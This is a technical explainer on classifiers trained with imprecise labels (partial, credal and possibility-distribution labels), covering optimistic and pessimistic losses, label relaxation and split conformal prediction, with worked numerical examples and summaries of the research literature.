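# Credal and Set-Valued Classifiers Trained on Imprecise Labels, and Their Relation to Conformal Prediction

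## Imprecise labels, sets of probabilities and conformal prediction

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Usually each example carries one label and each prediction names one class, but researchers have relaxed both restrictions. *Imprecise labels* leave open which class, or which probability distribution over the classes, is right. Some classifiers also return a set of candidate classes or candidate probability distributions. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical procedure for building such sets, using a trained classifier and labelled data held back from training. Its sets contain the true class at a rate the user chooses beforehand, provided that new inputs resemble the held-back data.

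### One photograph, five labels

Ten people classify a small, blurred photograph of an animal as a cat, a dog or a fox. Five answer cat, four dog and one fox. A data set could record this photograph in at least five ways.

| Kind of label | Label for this photograph | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Single class | cat | The majority answer |
| Partial label | cat or dog | The true class is one of these |
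| Annotator frequencies | cat 0.5, dog 0.4, fox 0.1 | Estimated probabilities of the classes |
| Credal label | every distribution with cat between 0.4 and 0.6, dog between 0.3 and 0.5, fox between 0 and 0.2 | The true distribution is one of these |
| Possibility distribution | cat 1, dog 0.8, fox 0.2 | Upper bounds on the probabilities |

Recording only a single class loses the disagreement, while a *partial label* keeps some of it as a set of candidate classes. Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data*, point out that often the only assumption behind such a label is that the true class is in the set. Under that assumption, the person who answered fox in the table was wrong.

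Annotator frequencies estimate the *label distribution*, the true class probabilities for a given input. If ten people label an input independently and five choose cat, the estimate of 0.5 for cat has a standard error of about 0.16. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) treat such frequencies as noisy versions of the true distribution and note that annotators disagree particularly often in language tasks.

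A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions over the classes, any of which may be the true one. It is usually convex, so every mixture of two members is also a member. A credal set used as the training target for one example is called a *credal label*. The margins of 0.1 in the table are for illustration, and ten votes would justify wider ones.

A *possibility distribution* gives each class a degree from 0 to 1, with at least one class at 1. *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (Lienen, Demir and Hüllermeier, 2023) treats these degrees as upper bounds, so the total probability of any group of classes cannot exceed the largest degree in the group. If the degrees are 1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for fox, then fox has a probability of at most 0.2, and dog and fox together have at most 0.8, which leaves at least 0.2 for cat. The three degrees therefore define a credal set. A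 partial label can be written the same way, with degree 1 for cat and dog and 0 for fox. Training on any of these sets requires a special loss function, typically one that does not penalize a prediction inside the set.

A partial label expresses uncertainty about one true class, while a credal label expresses uncertainty about a true distribution over classes. A real animal in a photograph has one true class, even if nobody can identify it from the image. Credal labels suit questions such as whether one sentence implies another, where informed people continue to disagree and the distribution of their answers may be all there is to know.

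### Three kinds of prediction

An ordinary neural network outputs one probability distribution over the classes, say 0.50 for cat, 0.42 for dog and 0.08 for fox. A *prediction set* is a set of classes, such as cat and dog. A *credal predictor* outputs a credal set, which is a set of candidate distributions, for each input. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, covers all three, as well as a related Bayesian approach that puts a probability distribution over the candidate distributions.

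A set of distributions can separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single distribution does not. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the toss. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A network might produce the distribution (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) after training on thousands of similar photographs, of which half showed cats and two fifths dogs, or for a photograph unlike anything in its training data.

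A credal set does separate them, and for three classes a triangle with one class at each corner shows how. Each point of the triangle represents one distribution. The cat corner gives cat a probability of 1, the midpoint of the cat–dog side gives cat and dog 1/2 each, and the centre gives each class 1/3. A credal set is a region of the triangle. The credal label in the table is a small hexagon around (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with one edge along the cat–dog side. The possibility distribution in the table corresponds to a much larger region with four corners, which stretches from the cat corner most of the way to the dog corner.

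In such a drawing, as Javanmardi and colleagues explain, the size of the region shows epistemic uncertainty and its position shows aleatoric uncertainty. A single point at the centre means the learner knows that the outcome is completely random. A tiny region near a corner means the learner has little uncertainty of either kind. The whole triangle means complete ignorance. Position is a less reliable guide to aleatoric uncertainty when the region is large, since the whole triangle is also centred on the uniform distribution but doesn't show how random the outcome is.

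### Split conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction usually outputs prediction sets. The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, which splits the labelled data between training and calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains it using an image classifier with about 500 calibration images, although nine are enough to work through the method by hand.

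1. Train a classifier on one part of the data and keep the other part, the calibration set, out of training.
2. Choose a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how badly a candidate label fits an input according to the model. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. Compute it for the true label of each calibration example. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90.
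3. Choose an error rate α, here 0.2. With n calibration examples, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.60.
4. For a new input, score every class and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the new input has class probabilities (0.50, 0.42, 0.08). The scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92, so the prediction set consists of classes 1 and 2.

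The same set can also be found using *p-values*. The p-value of a class is the number of calibration scores at least as large as that class's score, plus one, divided by n + 1. A small p-value means that the input would look unusual beside the calibration data if it belonged to that class. Three calibration scores reach 0.50, so class 1 has a p-value of 4/10 = 0.4. Two reach 0.58, so class 2 gets 0.3. None reaches 0.92, so class 3 gets 0.1. The prediction set contains every class whose p-value exceeds α, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in general in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

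The p-values contain more information than any one prediction set because they determine the set for every error rate α. At α = 0.3, the set contains only class 1. At α = 0.05, it contains all three classes whatever the input, because the rule requires the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, and the convention is then to return every class. With nine examples, this happens at any error rate below one in ten. The p-values also resemble a possibility distribution, and some methods for making credal labels use this resemblance.

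### Why the rate holds

The procedure assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, because each card dealt changes what remains.

The score of the test example's true class and the nine calibration scores make ten scores in total. By exchangeability, if there are no ties, the true class's score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The prediction set misses the true class only when this score is above the eighth smallest calibration score, which means it ranks ninth or tenth, and this happens with probability 2/10. In general, the set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α, and without ties this probability exceeds 1 − α by at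 most 1/(n + 1).

The argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier, so a bad one reaches the same coverage rate, but with larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if the scores are random noise, the sets contain a random sample of the classes, large enough to reach the rate but useless. A good classifier gives small sets for easy inputs and larger ones for hard inputs.

The argument requires calibration data held out from training. A model tends to fit its training examples too well, so their scores would be too low, which would make the threshold too low.

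The rate is also an average over calibration sets, but a user has only one. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the coverage of a given threshold over all future inputs follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). In the example, the parameters are 8 and 2. The mean coverage is the guaranteed 0.80, but the standard deviation is 0.12, and about one calibration set in five would yield a true coverage below 70%. With 999 calibration examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.013.

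### Marginal and conditional coverage

Conformal prediction guarantees a level of *marginal coverage*, which is the share of all test cases in which the set contains the truth. It does not guarantee the same level of *conditional coverage*, which is that share computed separately for each input. An 80% guarantee therefore does not mean that the set for a particular input has an 80% chance of containing the truth, although most people probably read it that way.

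Suppose that three quarters of the photographs are sharp and one quarter are blurred. If the sets contain the true class for 95% of the sharp photographs and 35% of the blurred ones, their marginal coverage is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. The guarantee holds even though the sets miss the true class for about two thirds of the blurred photographs. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score in the worked example gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. They describe an alternative score that adds up the class probabilities from the highest down to that of the true class. For the input above, the three classes would score 0.50, 0.92 and 1.00. This alternative reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

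A better score cannot remove this problem entirely. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input recurs, a procedure with conditional coverage for every possible data distribution must be uninformative. For any input x and label y, we can alter the distribution slightly so that each example is exactly that pair with a tiny probability ε. The label at x is then certain to be y, so the procedure must include y there with probability at least 1 − α. But if ε is small enough, a sample of n examples will rarely contain this pair, so the procedure must behave almost identically under the original distribution and include y there too. Since this holds for any y, every label must appear at every input with probability at least 1 − α. With three classes and α = 0.2, the sets would hold at least 2.4 classes on average, whatever the data. A procedure that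 ignores the input and returns all three classes with probability 0.8, and an empty set otherwise, achieves the same coverage with sets of that average size.

Coverage within groups is still possible. If someone fixes the groups beforehand, such as sharp and blurred examples, and computes a separate threshold from the calibration examples in each, the coverage rate holds in each group. However, every group needs enough calibration data of its own, and coverage can still be uneven within a group.

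Both kinds of coverage depend on the test data resembling the calibration data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is later applied to. It breaks exchangeability, so the ranking argument no longer holds.

### Other yardsticks

Coverage applies to sets. For single distributions, the common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 inputs where its confidence is 0.9, and on 60 of 100 where its confidence is 0.6, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. A classifier with a low ECE can still be poor, since one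 that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies scores close to zero.

In this literature, "calibration" can mean either the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies or the step in which conformal prediction sets its threshold. A classifier may have a very high expected calibration error (ECE) and still yield prediction sets with the guaranteed marginal coverage.

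Two further tests assess whether an uncertainty score is useful. In *selective prediction*, the classifier may decline its most uncertain cases, and the evaluator scores it on the rest. *Out-of-distribution detection* uses the uncertainty score to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. According to Hofman and colleagues, this test is most often used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, on the reasoning that inputs from a source absent from the training data are the clearest case of such uncertainty.

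### Two lineages

Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probability, set out in its standard form in Peter Walley's 1991 book. The theory's central idea is to represent knowledge as a set of probability distributions when the evidence does not single one out. Zaffalon (1999), in *A Credal Approach to Naive Classification*, applied this idea to the naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that multiplies the overall probability of each class by the probability of each observed attribute given that class. Ordinary naive Bayes starts from a single prior distribution, and when data are scarce, the choice of prior can determine the predicted class. The credal version starts from a set of priors and updates each one.

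*Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) uses Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model to update probabilities from data. In its simplest form, if m of N observations belong to a class, the model puts the probability of that class between m/(N + s) and (m + s)/(N + s), where s is a small constant, usually 1 or 2. With s = 2 and ten training examples, of which five are cats, four are dogs and one is a fox, the probability of a cat lies between 0.42 and 0.58, and that of a dog between 0.33 and 0.50. With ten times as many examples in the same proportions, the ranges shrink to 0.49–0.51 for a cat and 0.39–0.41 for a dog, which reflects lower epistemic uncertainty but unchanged aleatoric uncertainty.

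The method is generally known by the title of Zaffalon's journal article, *The naive credal classifier* (2002). One class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the credal set, and the classifier returns all classes that no other class dominates. With ten examples, the ranges for cat and dog overlap and neither dominates, so it returns both, but with a hundred, cat dominates and it returns only cat. In this older usage, "credal classifier" means a classifier that can return several classes, whereas a credal predictor returns the set of distributions itself.

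Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, tested an extended version that also handles missing values. They split the test inputs by whether the credal classifier returned one class or several, and measured the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes on each part. On every data set, naive Bayes was much less accurate on the inputs that got several classes, which is good evidence that those inputs really are hard to classify. They also found the credal classifier too cautious at times, especially with missing data, because it allows for the worst process that could have removed the values.

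Conformal prediction has different origins. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to papers by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders in 1999, and further back to rank tests and to the tolerance regions that statisticians studied in the 1940s. The original method, now called full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate label of every new input, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer wrote the first book on the subject in 2005, and *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) is based on a lecture Glenn Shafer gave that year.

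A credal classifier and a conformal predictor can both return "cat or dog", but for different reasons. A credal classifier returns more classes when the learner lacks knowledge, while a conformal set grows whenever the true class is liable to get a low probability, whether from lack of knowledge or from randomness. For example, the dominance rule returns only class 1 for the single distribution (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), because 0.50 is more than 0.42 and there are no other distributions to check. The conformal set for the same probabilities contained two classes. Conformal sets also contain the true class at a guaranteed rate, whereas the older credal methods, as Javanmardi and colleagues remark, come with no formal guarantee.

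### Precise labels in, sets out, and the reverse

Standard conformal prediction takes precise labels and outputs sets, whereas partial-label learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on sets of candidate classes, outputs precise predictions. Javanmardi and colleagues, who draw this contrast, find it odd that partial-label learning does this, since ambiguity in the training data is all the more reason for predictions to reflect it.

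The obvious remedy is to combine the two, but step 2 of the procedure needs the score of the true label. Suppose the blurred photograph is one of the calibration examples, its label is "cat or dog", and the model gives the probabilities (0.50, 0.42, 0.08). Its score is 0.50 if the animal is a cat and 0.58 if it is a dog, and the label does not determine which score is correct.

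## Theory: training losses that accept a set of answers

The label "cat or dog" causes the same difficulty in training as in calibration. Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. For a single true class, the usual loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives that class. With the prediction (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), the loss is 0.69 if the animal is a cat and 0.87 if it is a dog, but training needs a single number.

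### The best case and the worst case

The *optimistic loss* is the smallest loss that any answer in the set would give, here 0.69. The *pessimistic loss* is the largest, here 0.87. For a credal label Q, the optimistic loss is the minimum of L(q, p) over all q in Q, and the pessimistic loss is the maximum, where L(q, p) is the loss of a prediction p when the target is the distribution q.

For the blurred photograph, the optimistic loss keeps falling as the network's probability for cat rises towards 1, whereas the pessimistic loss is smallest when cat and dog each have probability 1/2. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) recommend optimism when the training data contain errors that the learner might correct, and pessimism to guard against the worst conditions the classifier could meet in use.

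The argument for the optimistic loss is that it can *disambiguate* labels. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2021) explains that minimizing the sum of optimistic losses over a data set amounts to choosing one member of every set and fitting the model to the chosen members, with the choices made to minimize the total loss. Other examples therefore help to settle each ambiguous one. If the data contain a hundred similar photographs labelled "cat", a network that fits them will also give cat a high probability for the ambiguous photograph, and "cat" becomes the label with the lowest loss. The same mechanism can also reinforce a chance preference. If few other examples bear on the photograph and the network happens to start out favouring dog, the optimistic loss pushes it further towards dog.

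### When partial labels are enough

Whether disambiguation finds the right classes depends on how the sets arise. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, assume that every set contains the true class and that some classifier in the family under study gets every input right. They define the *ambiguity degree* γ as the largest probability, over all inputs and wrong classes, that the wrong class appears in the set with the true one. If γ is below 1 and the family is not too complex, a classifier that agrees with every set in a large enough sample will, with high probability, have a low error rate.

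The reason is that whenever a classifier is wrong, the set excludes its answer with probability at least 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9 and a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, each set has at least a 0.5% chance of excluding its answer, and the chance that none of 1,000 sets does so is below 1%.

*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) uses a related condition, that the true class is the only one belonging to every set that can occur with a given input. The simplest optimistic loss is 0 if the predicted class is in the set and 1 otherwise. Under this condition, its average is zero for the true class and positive for every other class, so minimizing it recovers the right classifier.

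Both conditions fail if two classes always appear together. If annotators cannot tell dogs from wolves and write "dog or wolf" for both, then γ is 1. A classifier that calls all these animals dogs and one that calls them all wolves both have zero loss, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish the two classifiers.

A less obvious failure occurs when the true class is random given the input. Suppose that among photographs with a certain kind of blur, 60% show cats and 40% show dogs, and nothing in the image distinguishes them. The annotators, who saw the animals, write "dog" for every dog, but for cats they write "cat or dog" nine times in ten and "cat" otherwise. The labels are then "dog" for 40% of the photographs, "cat or dog" for 54% and "cat" for 6%. Predicting cat contradicts 40% of the labels and predicting dog contradicts 6%, so the optimistic learner chooses dog and is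 wrong 60% of the time. The ambiguity degree is only 0.9, but the guarantee does not apply because no classifier gets every input right.

A pessimistic learner would also choose dog, because it counts "cat or dog" against both answers, and more of the remaining labels are "dog" than "cat". The error occurs because the annotators hesitate more over one class than the other. If they wrote "cat or dog" for half of the cats and half of the dogs, cat would contradict 20% of the labels and dog 30%, and the optimistic learner would correctly choose cat.

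### Label relaxation

Credal labels let a learner accept a range of predictions without choosing among them. Lienen and Hüllermeier use them in a method for image collections in which most images have no label, so the network has to generate labels for them. They replace a hard label, which puts all the probability on one class, with the set of all distributions that give this class at least 1 − β. At β = 0 the set contains only the hard label, and at β = 1 it contains every distribution, which suits an unlabelled image.

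Their loss uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of a target q from a prediction p, which is the sum of qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ) over the classes. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The *label relaxation* loss is the minimum of this divergence over all targets q in the credal set. It is zero if the prediction lies in the set, and otherwise it is the divergence of the nearest member from the prediction.

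Suppose the label is class 1, β is 0.1 (the value that Hofman and colleagues use in their benchmark) and the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). This prediction lies outside the set because 0.7 is less than 0.9. To find the nearest member, split the divergence into two parts:

- One part compares the target's division of mass between class 1 and everything else with the prediction's. It grows as the target for class 1 moves up from 0.7, so the best permitted value is the smallest one, 0.9.
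- The other part compares how the target and the prediction divide the rest between classes 2 and 3. It is zero if the target keeps the predicted ratio of 2 to 1.

The target is therefore (0.9, 0.067, 0.033). The probabilities of classes 2 and 3 both shrink by a factor of three, so the loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116. A hard label would give a loss of log(1/0.7) = 0.357.

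A network usually computes a raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is then the predicted probability minus the target. The slopes are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for the hard label and (−0.2, 0.133, 0.067) for the relaxed label. Relaxation here reduces each slope to two thirds of its size without changing its sign, and the relaxed slopes reach zero when the predicted probability of class 1 reaches 0.9.

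*Label smoothing*, an older remedy for overconfidence, always trains the network towards a single fixed target. It moves a little of the probability from the hard label to all classes equally, so with three classes and a strength of 0.1 the target is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). If the network predicts (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), smoothing pulls the probability of class 1 down towards 0.933, whereas relaxation leaves the prediction unchanged.

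Relaxation has a drawback when classes are random. Lienen and Hüllermeier intend a credal label to contain the true distribution, as a confidence interval is meant to contain a true parameter. Suppose photographs show a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. Relaxed labels with β = 0.1 require a probability of at least 0.9 for cat in 70% of cases and at least 0.9 for dog in the other 30%, so neither set contains the true distribution. The expected relaxed loss is lowest when the predicted probability of cat is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, whereas ordinary cross-entropy with hard labels would recover 0.70. The relaxed loss can thus correct an overconfident network, but it distorts the probabilities if there is enough data to learn them accurately.

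### Possibility distributions

Label relaxation treats all classes other than the labelled one alike. A possibility distribution can set a different upper limit on each class's probability, for instance 0.4 for class 2 and 0.1 for class 3. Lienen and colleagues obtain these limits from conformal p-values, but their loss works with limits from any source.

For the degrees (1, 0.4, 0.1), the credal set contains every distribution q that satisfies two inequalities:

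- q₃ ≤ 0.1
- q₂ + q₃ ≤ 0.4

The definition bounds the probability of every group of classes, but most of these bounds are redundant. If the classes are sorted from least to most possible, it is enough to require, for each i, that the total probability of the first i classes is at most the possibility degree of the i-th. Any other group is contained in the group that ends at its most possible class, and both have the same bound, so its bound follows. Ten classes therefore need nine inequalities instead of 1,022.

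The optimistic loss is again the KL divergence from the nearest member of the set. Lienen and colleagues compute it with an algorithm that finds the largest block of classes it can rescale together. A block consists of one class and all unassigned classes of equal or lower degree. Its total mass is its highest degree minus the mass already assigned, and the algorithm divides this mass among the classes in proportion to their predicted probabilities. For the prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which violates both inequalities, the algorithm runs as follows.

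1. The block of all three classes has mass 1. Rescaling leaves the prediction unchanged, so the algorithm rejects this block.
2. The block of classes 2 and 3 has mass 0.4. Dividing it in the ratio 3 to 2 gives 0.24 and 0.16, but class 3 may have at most 0.1. The algorithm rejects this block too.
3. Class 3 alone gets 0.1, which violates nothing. The algorithm accepts it.
4. Classes 1 and 2 now share the remaining 0.9 in the ratio 5 to 3, which gives 0.5625 and 0.3375. Classes 2 and 3 would then have 0.4375 together, more than 0.4, so the algorithm rejects this block.
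5. Class 2 alone gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the algorithm accepts it.
6. Class 1 gets what is left, 0.6.

The target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the loss is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.3 × log 1 + 0.1 × log 0.5 = 0.040. The slopes are −0.1 for class 1, zero for class 2 and 0.1 for class 3.

The ratios of target to prediction show that no other member is nearer. They are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5, so they fall as the degree of possibility falls. An inequality can only lower the targets of classes relative to those of more possible ones. Since the problem is convex, a permitted target is the nearest one if its ratios never rise from more possible to less possible classes and drop only where an inequality holds with equality. Lienen and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the nearest member for every prediction and every possibility distribution. Its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number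 of classes, although they report that the average is much lower.

A relaxed label is the special case (1, β, β), and the partial label "cat or dog" is (1, 1, 0). With the prediction (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), the partial label gives the target (0.543, 0.457, 0) and a loss of −log 0.92 = 0.083. The optimistic loss over the two classes was 0.69, and it reaches zero only when one of them has all the probability. The loss here penalizes only the probability of a fox, so the other examples determine how the rest is divided between cat and dog.

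### Keeping the order of the classes

A possibility distribution also ranks the classes, and the inequalities do not preserve this ranking. Baaj and Marquis (2026), in *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data*, give the example (1, 0.51, 0.50). Its credal set requires only that class 1 has probability at least 0.49 and that classes 1 and 2 together have probability at least 0.50. The distribution (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) meets both requirements, even though class 2 is the most probable and class 1 is the most possible. A network that predicts this distribution has zero loss under the algorithm of Lienen and colleagues.

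Baaj and Marquis therefore add constraints on the probability gaps between neighbouring classes in the ranking. If one class has a higher degree than the next, its probability must exceed the next one's by at least a small positive amount, with an optional upper limit on the gap. Classes with equal degrees must have equal probabilities.

Such constraints could contradict each other or the original inequalities. To prevent this, Baaj and Marquis base the limits on one distribution that satisfies all of them. To compute it, they divide the possibility degrees into layers and share each layer equally among the classes that reach it. For the degrees (1, 0.4, 0.1), all three classes reach the layer from 0 to 0.1, so each gets 0.033. Classes 1 and 2 share the layer from 0.1 to 0.4 and get 0.15 each, and class 1 alone gets the remaining 0.6. The resulting distribution, (0.783, 0.183, 0.033), is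 also the centre of gravity of the credal set. The gaps between its successive probabilities are 0.6 and 0.15. At least one distribution satisfies all the constraints as long as each lower limit is no larger than the corresponding gap and each upper limit is no smaller.

The rule for ties has a drawback for partial labels. "Cat or dog" gives cat and dog the same degree, so the only distribution left is 1/2 for each, and other examples can no longer help determine which animal it was. Equal degrees may mean that two classes are equally likely or that the annotator could not compare them, and the rule is appropriate only in the first case. Baaj and Marquis also restrict the prediction to classes with a positive degree and rescale it before computing the loss, so their loss does not penalize probability on a class that the label rules out completely.

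With n classes there are now 3(n − 1) constraints, and the block algorithm no longer applies. Baaj and Marquis use *Dykstra's algorithm*, which cycles through the constraints and projects onto one at a time. Before projecting onto a constraint again, it undoes the correction that constraint caused in the previous cycle. Without this step, cycling would still lead to a distribution that satisfies every constraint, but not always to the nearest one.

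Each projection has an explicit formula. If a group of classes must have total probability b but has only s, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the classes in the group by b/s and all others by (1 − b)/(1 − s). If the gap between the probabilities of two classes is too small, it multiplies one by a factor E, divides the other by E, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A quadratic equation determines E.

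In their worked example, the degrees are again (1, 0.51, 0.50) and the prediction is (0.48, 0.261, 0.259). The prediction violates only the constraint that class 1 must have a probability of at least 0.49. Multiplying class 1 by 0.49/0.48 and the others by 0.51/0.52 gives (0.49, 0.256, 0.254), which also satisfies all the other constraints, so one step is enough.

The order constraints have little effect when the minimum gaps are tiny, and Baaj and Marquis set them to at most one billionth in their experiments. For the prediction (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the nearest permitted distribution is then practically a tie, (0.495, 0.495, 0.010), and the loss is only 0.00005. Training therefore discourages the network from reversing the ranking but does almost nothing to separate the classes.

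The method is also slower. In Baaj and Marquis's laptop tests with 100 classes, it took an average of 12 cycles and 4 milliseconds to reduce the largest constraint violation to 0.001. Reaching 0.0001 took 144 cycles and 50 milliseconds, and reaching 0.00000001 took about 3,000 cycles and just over a second. They judge this fast enough for practical use, but training needs a new projection for every example at every step. At 50 milliseconds per projection, a batch of 256 examples would take about 13 seconds without parallel computation. For a plain possibility distribution, the exact block algorithm is the better choice.

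Dykstra's algorithm is more useful for credal sets of other shapes. It works for any non-empty set defined by bounds on the total probability of groups of classes and on the differences between class probabilities. It could therefore handle the credal label from the opening example, a hexagon that no possibility distribution can express.

### Two heads instead of one

All these losses train a network that outputs a single distribution, so its predictions no longer show how imprecise the labels were. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, keep this information by using both optimism and pessimism. Their *pessimistic-optimistic credal classifier* (POCC) has one shared network body with two output layers, called heads. Training minimizes the average over all examples of

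max L(q, p₋) + min L(q, p₊),

where p₋ is the output of the pessimistic head, p₊ is the output of the optimistic head, L is cross-entropy, and both the maximum and the minimum run over all q in the credal label.

Wang and Chau build the credal label from a single distribution, such as annotator frequencies. They keep the probability of the top class as a lower bound and leave the remaining mass free to go to any class. For example, frequencies of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox become the set of all distributions that give cat at least 0.5. This set contains the original frequencies but loses the information that dog received four times as many votes as fox. It has the same form as a relaxed label, but α is the free mass in Lienen and Hüllermeier and the lower bound in Wang and Chau.

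Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so its maximum and minimum occur when all the free mass goes to one class, and one pass through the classes finds both. The pessimistic target puts the free mass on the class with the lowest probability under the pessimistic head, and the optimistic target puts it on the class with the highest probability under the optimistic head. If both heads output (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), the pessimistic target is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the optimistic target is (1, 0, 0).

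The optimistic target here is the hard label "cat", which shows how this loss differs from label relaxation. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, a measure of how spread out the target is. For a fixed target the entropy is constant, so both losses train a network in the same way. When the loss is minimised over a set of targets, the entropy varies, so cross-entropy includes a penalty on spread-out targets that the KL divergence lacks. The table compares the losses for a label that gives class 1 a probability of at least 0.9.

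| Prediction | Hard label | Label relaxation (KL) | Optimistic cross-entropy | Pessimistic cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.357 | 0.116 | 0.357 | 0.551 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.394 |
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.030 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.488 |

Label relaxation gives the same loss to the last two predictions because both lie inside the set. Optimistic cross-entropy is lower for the more confident one. Whenever the head ranks the labelled class first, it equals the hard-label loss, regardless of how much probability mass the label leaves unassigned. Pessimistic cross-entropy is higher for the more confident prediction and has its minimum at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05).

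Hanselle and colleagues describe label relaxation as the minimum expected loss over the set, which with cross-entropy gives the fourth column of the table, not the third. They use cross-entropy for their pessimistic loss because, they argue, the KL version grows without limit as the probability of the least probable class approaches zero, but the cross-entropy version does too.

If the network could fit the label "cat at least 0.5" perfectly, the pessimistic head would settle at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), splitting the free mass evenly, and the optimistic head's loss would be lowest at (1, 0, 0). The optimistic head can get stuck elsewhere when the label reserves less than half of the mass for the labelled class. For example, if 0.4 is reserved for cat, a head that already predicts dog can settle at (0.4, 0.6, 0).

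POCC outputs the credal set of all mixtures of its two heads' outputs, which is a line segment in the triangle. Its single prediction is the segment's midpoint, here (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). Its uncertainty score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' outputs. Here the score is 0.5, which equals the mass that the label left free.

Wang and Chau call this score epistemic, in the sense that the annotations leave the right distribution open. That reading is doubtful for annotator frequencies, because the score depends on the vote shares and not on the number of votes. If 500 people split in the same proportions as the original ten, the estimates would be about seven times as precise, but the credal label and the ideal score would stay the same. The ranges in Zaffalon's classifier would narrow. POCC's score largely measures disagreement among annotators, which may be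 aleatoric.

### The risk bound and its assumptions

Wang and Chau prove a bound on the *risk* of the averaged prediction, meaning its expected cross-entropy on new data. They compare it with the lowest risk achievable by any single-output predictor that the same network could represent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

4ℜ + 2B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + η + L·E[d].

The first term contains ℜ, a measure of how flexible the network is. The next term covers sampling error, where n is the number of training examples and B is an upper limit on the loss. η is the amount by which training falls short of the best achievable fit. In the last term, d is the size of the credal label, defined as the largest total variation distance between two of its members. E[d] is the average of d over inputs, and L is a limit on how much a prediction's loss can vary between classes. For Wang and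 Chau's labels, d equals the free mass.

This last term is the penalty for imprecise labels. The proof first uses the convexity of cross-entropy to show that the risk of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the two heads' risks. If the credal labels contain the true distributions, the true risk of any predictor lies between its best-case and worst-case risks and differs from either by at most L·E[d]. Half of the penalty arises because the optimistic head's training loss may be lower than its true risk, and the other half because the pessimistic loss of the predictor used for comparison may be higher than that predictor's true risk.

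The imprecision penalty can be large. If the raw scores lie between −A and A, then L is 2A and B is log K + 2A for K classes. With ten classes, A = 5, an average free mass of 0.1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.33 and the penalty is 1.0, while a uniform guess has a risk of only 2.30. Ten times as much data reduces the sampling term to 0.11 but leaves the penalty at 1.0. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter but does not usefully predict performance.

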